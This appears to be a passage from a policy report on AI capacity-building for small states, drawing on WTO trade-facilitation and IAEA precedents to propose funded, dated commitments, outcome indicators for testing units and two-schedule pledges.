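| What | about health, in a main local language, with answers from local clinicians and a licence to change and reuse them, | The institutes can't just hand over the English tests they already have |
| By when | by 30 June 2028, and shall revise a quarter of them every year until 2032. | The promise outlasts most of the ministers who make it |
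| With what money | A and B shall each pay $68,000, in addition to existing aid. | A and B have to show that they didn't take the money from another aid programme |
| Who reports | Every January, each regulator shall publish what it received and which evaluations it ran with it. | A and B lose control of the story, and C to F have to admit it if the questions sit unused |
| What follows a failure | If a set is six months late, the regulator may pay clinicians to write it, and A and B shall refund the cost. | A and B take on a bill that they don't control |

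At the prices used for the five-person unit, each set costs $17,000 to write and $4,250 a year to revise. Four sets with four revisions each come to $136,000, about half the unit's annual cost, so nearly all the difficulty is political.

The providers will probably strike out the last line, the refund, first. Losing it would matter less than it seems, because no court would enforce it. The names, the date and the January report matter more, because they let a journalist find out that State B is late.

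### The WTO precedent: a duty that waits for help

The clause above requires only the providers to deliver anything. A country receiving help may also take on duties of its own, such as testing every medical chatbot, that it can't carry out until the help arrives. The World Trade Organization (WTO) dealt with a similar problem in *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, a treaty on faster customs procedures that took effect in February 2017. Each developing country sorts the treaty's measures into three categories for itself. The last column of the table lists AI duties that a small state might put in each category.

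| Category | When the customs duty starts | A possible AI duty |
|---|---|---|
| A | When the treaty takes effect, or within a year for the least-developed countries | Publish a list of the AI systems that the government uses |
| B | On a later date that the country sets | Report serious AI incidents to other countries |
| C | On a later date that the country sets, after outside help has given it the capacity | Test every medical chatbot in the local language before patients use it |

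Category C sets deadlines for both donors and recipients. A least-developed country had one year to list its Category C measures and another to describe the help it needed. Within two more years, it and its donors had to report what they had arranged. They then had up to 18 months to report progress, and the country had to give a definite date for carrying out each measure. A country that misses this last deadline without asking for more time must carry out the measure within a year, so it can't avoid the obligation by not giving a date.

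A country that is running late and gives notice can take up to 18 extra months, or three years if it is among the least developed, without anyone's permission. If it still lacks the capacity after that and can't get a longer extension, five independent experts examine the case. Other members can't bring a legal dispute over the measure while the experts work.

WTO members finished their second review of the treaty on 4 December 2026. The WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) reports that 162 of the 166 members have ratified the treaty. The rate of notified implementation commitments has risen from 71.6 percent at the end of 2021 to 89.6 percent, and from 34.2 to 72.3 percent among the least-developed countries. Members also reported practical results, including a border crossing time cut from 72 hours to 30 minutes.

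The rate may make the treaty look more successful than it is. The WTO's database relies entirely on members' own notifications (WTO, 2026), and a commitment appears to count toward the rate once its date has passed. The member profile on the same page lists Category C dates as late as December 2040.

The donors' side is much weaker. They "agree to facilitate" help on "mutually agreed terms", the same escape phrase as in the UN's resolution on AI capacity-building. The WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026) shows where this had led by February 2026. Of 1,144 Category C measures in 97 countries:

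- 296 had a donor arrangement
- 150 had none
- 31 were already in operation, at the country's own expense
- 667 had an unknown status

Nine years after the treaty took effect, the official record did not show whether help existed for 58 percent of the measures that depended on it. Members had also asked for 364 extensions, 75 of them for the third time. They most often postponed the "single window", a system that lets traders send their documents to every border agency at once. Like AI testing, it needs software and cooperation among several agencies.

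Funding is also uncertain. According to eTrade for all, a WTO facility that helps countries find donors has assisted 46 developing members. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that several groups of developing countries said in October 2026 that they were worried about the facility's future.

AI differs from customs in three ways that affect the design. First, exporters in rich countries gain directly when a poor country's border speeds up, so their governments have a reason to pay for it. They gain much less when a small state refuses a bad chatbot, although that state's incident reports could be useful to them. Second, a customs service controls its own border, while a tester needs access that only the vendor can give, so an AI version would also need duties for companies. Third, and most seriously, an untested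 chatbot could give patients dangerous dosing advice while the country waits for help, whereas a slow border costs money. A Category C duty to test should therefore come with a simple interim rule, such as passing every question about doses to a nurse until testing starts.

### The IAEA precedent: no help without safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes safety a condition of its help. Under its 1956 Statute, a country can ask the Agency for materials, equipment or services for a peaceful nuclear project. The Agency may send someone to examine the plan. Before approving the project, the board considers whether the country has enough money and technical staff, and whether its proposed health and safety standards are adequate.

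The country then signs an agreement that sets out the safeguards. The Agency can require safety measures, ask for operating records and progress reports, and send inspectors. If the country breaks the conditions and doesn't correct this within a reasonable time, the Agency can suspend the help and take its materials back.

The rule for radiation sources, such as those in radiotherapy machines, is the most relevant to AI. Mroz, Reber and colleagues explain in *Why an Effective National Regulatory Infrastructure Is Essential* that the IAEA supplies these sources only to countries with a working national system of radiation regulation. They work for the IAEA, so their paper is a better guide to the rule than to how strictly the IAEA applies it. A country without a regulator can get help to build one, including training courses, visits to more experienced regulators, software for managing inspections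 and a standard self-assessment. Foreign regulators also carry out peer reviews.

Under the IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules*, the recipient government defines the nature, extent and scope of the help, and the definition must be "as precise as possible". A health ministry that has ranked its AI systems and listed the gaps could write such a definition. The conditions don't seem to have made the help rare, since 149 countries and territories received technical cooperation in 2022, according to IAEA (2023).

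The approach that Wiaterek and colleagues recommend for AI depends on having something scarce to withhold. A chatbot is delivered over the internet, and no international body can take it back. A vendor can also change an AI model overnight, after an inspection has ended.

The development banks come closest to having the Agency's leverage, because they finance many of the systems. A bank could refuse to fund a clinic's AI system until a named regulator has the power, staff and access to test it. But countries without a regulator, mostly the poorest, might then get nothing, and their patients might turn to general chatbots. A bank that copies the condition should therefore also help countries build a regulator, as the Agency does, and pay for that first.

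### Counting what was delivered and what changed

Outputs are what a provider delivers, such as places on a course or tools on a website, while outcomes are changes in the receiving country, such as a tester who is still in her post two years later. Providers mostly report outputs. For example, a table that Latvia's State Environmental Service compiled from IAEA annual reports shows that 4 Latvian fellows and scientific visitors and 16 course participants received training in 2025, but it has no column for what they did next.

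For a small testing unit, five outcomes would be enough:

| Outcome | Data source | How to game it | How to catch the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained testers still in post after two years | Payroll and job descriptions | Give the title of "AI tester" to the person who fixes the printers | Ask each tester for the last evaluation she signed |
| Evaluations completed without outside help | The full record of questions and replies | Choose an easy system, or let a consultant write the report | Have the staff rerun part of it while a visitor watches |
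| Deployments changed because of a test | The test report and the amended contract | Credit the test with a change that the vendor had already planned | Compare the dates, and ask the vendor |
| Share of high-risk systems tested this year | The national list of AI systems | Leave awkward systems off the list | Compare the list with government payments, and ask hospitals about free trials |
| Share of the unit's salaries that the government pays | The published budget | Move money from elsewhere in the same regulator | Follow the regulator's total budget for several years |

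The third outcome needs the most careful interpretation. If no deployment changes in a year, that may only mean that the systems were good. But no changes after five years and 40 evaluations would suggest that either the tests are too easy or nobody acts on the results.

Percentages also mean little when the regulator has two testers, because a single resignation cuts retention to 50 percent. Knowing why the tester left is more useful.

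It would be safer for donors to pay the salaries regardless of results and use the indicators to decide when to send someone to ask questions. Donors will be tempted to pay by results instead, but a donor that pays for each evaluation will get a lot of short evaluations of harmless systems.

### Grading countries from public documents

Visiting every country is expensive, so researchers often grade countries from what they can find online. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, gives 24 countries a tier from S (the best) to D on each of 22 indicators. One indicator is the provision of capacity-building. The study doesn't publish overall scores or rankings.

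| Tier for capacity-building | What the researchers have to find |
|---|---|
| S | Public training at home, a programme for other countries, published guidance, tools that others can use, and records of updates |
| A | All of these except the updates |
| B | Training at home, plus guidance, tools or updates |
| C | Training at home, guidance or tools |
| D | None of the three that would earn a C |

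A country that doesn't help other countries can get at most a B, however well it has used foreign help. The grade therefore mostly measures what a country provides. The researchers also don't ask whether anyone who took the training can now test a model.

Capacity-building is among neither the strongest nor the weakest indicators that the study lists for the 24 countries. For related skills, about two thirds of the countries have "relatively stable arrangements", meaning tier S or A, for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40 percent have them for red-teaming and system-level evaluation, and only about a quarter have them for reporting incidents. High-income countries do best overall. Upper-middle-income countries do about as well as the poorer group, which consists only of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The study therefore offers almost no evidence about small, poor states.

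China is among the countries assessed, and several large Chinese companies contributed to the report. The published criteria limit the risk of bias because anyone can repeat the search. Qiao and colleagues also warn that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that none exists.

That warning matters most for the countries that capacity-building is meant to help. Suppose the small state's medicines regulator has two excellent testers who have stopped a dangerous chatbot but published nothing. If the state has no training, guidance or tools online, it gets a D, while a neighbour that once posted a manual nobody reads gets a C. The search would also miss work that a government suppresses, such as the audit of the child-welfare model, which the clients who commissioned it never released.

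Public documents can also become harder to access over time. The Trade Facilitation Agreement requires governments to publish certain information and tell the WTO where to find it. In February 2026, 1,821 of the 4,423 web links they had submitted (41 percent) appeared to be broken or hard to open.

A search of public documents can show whether a country has a law, a budget line or a named office. Qiao and colleagues also ask for records of real action on some indicators, but a document search can't show how skilled a unit is. A better check would work like the tests given to medical laboratories, which have to identify samples whose contents the tester already knows. A visiting tester could give the unit an unfamiliar chatbot with ten planted faults and two weeks to find them. One visit would cost more than grading the country online, so donors could use document searches to decide where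 to look and reserve the practical test for units they fund.

### Precise promises or loose ones

One argument for loose wording is that more countries will accept it. The New Delhi Declaration commits the 92 countries that endorsed it to almost nothing. Far fewer would endorse a text that specified sums and dates, and those that stayed out might include some that could later have been persuaded to help. Loose commitments can also be tightened later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no binding limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later, and by 1990 governments had agreed on a fund to help developing countries comply.

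Precision may also lower ambition, because a government that has to name a number can choose one it was going to reach anyway.

Past pledges provide some evidence on the other side:

| Promise | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023: governments "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity | None | Nobody can say whether they kept it |
| Seoul, 2024: AI companies will publish frameworks for managing severe risks | February 2025 | About 10 of the first 16 signatories had done so, one of them in draft |
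| Global Digital Compact, 2024: the UN Secretary-General will propose ways to finance AI capacity-building | September 2025 | His report came out in July 2025, but no public pledge of money seems to have followed |
| ITU's AI Skills Coalition, 2025: train 10,000 people | End of 2025 | ITU reported 20,000 learners, but not how many finished |
| New Delhi, 2026: the Trusted AI Commons | None | It doesn't appear to have been operating by early December 2026 |
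| Copenhagen climate summit, 2009: rich countries will raise $100 billion a year for developing ones | 2020 | They raised about $83 billion in 2020 and first passed the target in 2022, by the OECD's count |

The table shows that a deadline makes failure visible. Critics could press rich countries about the $17 billion shortfall in 2020 because the target was well known. Nobody set a date for the Trusted AI Commons, so it can't be judged late. Six promises are far too few to prove that deadlines help get promises kept, and people may set deadlines mainly for those they expect to keep.

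The table also shows that organisations deliver what the wording of a commitment requires and often little more. The Seoul companies had to publish a document, so a draft counted, while ITU reported learner numbers because its commitment was to train people.

Loose wording doesn't always persuade countries to sign. The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc notes, but the United States and China still didn't sign it.

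The main weakness in the case for starting with loose commitments is that somebody has to tighten them later. Under the ozone treaty, the same parties met regularly and could amend the same text. Each AI summit has a new host and a new declaration, so governments have mostly replaced old promises instead of strengthening them.

The Trade Facilitation Agreement suggests that negotiators can combine a common text with commitments specific to each country. Almost every WTO member ratified the same text, and each developing country attached its own list of dates. The treaty's flaw was that donors didn't have to commit specific sums, although recipients had to give dates. An AI text could correct this with two schedules. Less-resourced countries would use one to list their duties and the help they need with each, and providers would use the other to enter a sum, a date and a named recipient. A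 government could still sign the main text without promising anything, but its blank page would be public.

The next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, would be a reasonable place to propose the schedules. Two providers and four regulators could fill in the first pages there, without waiting for the other 187 UN members to agree.
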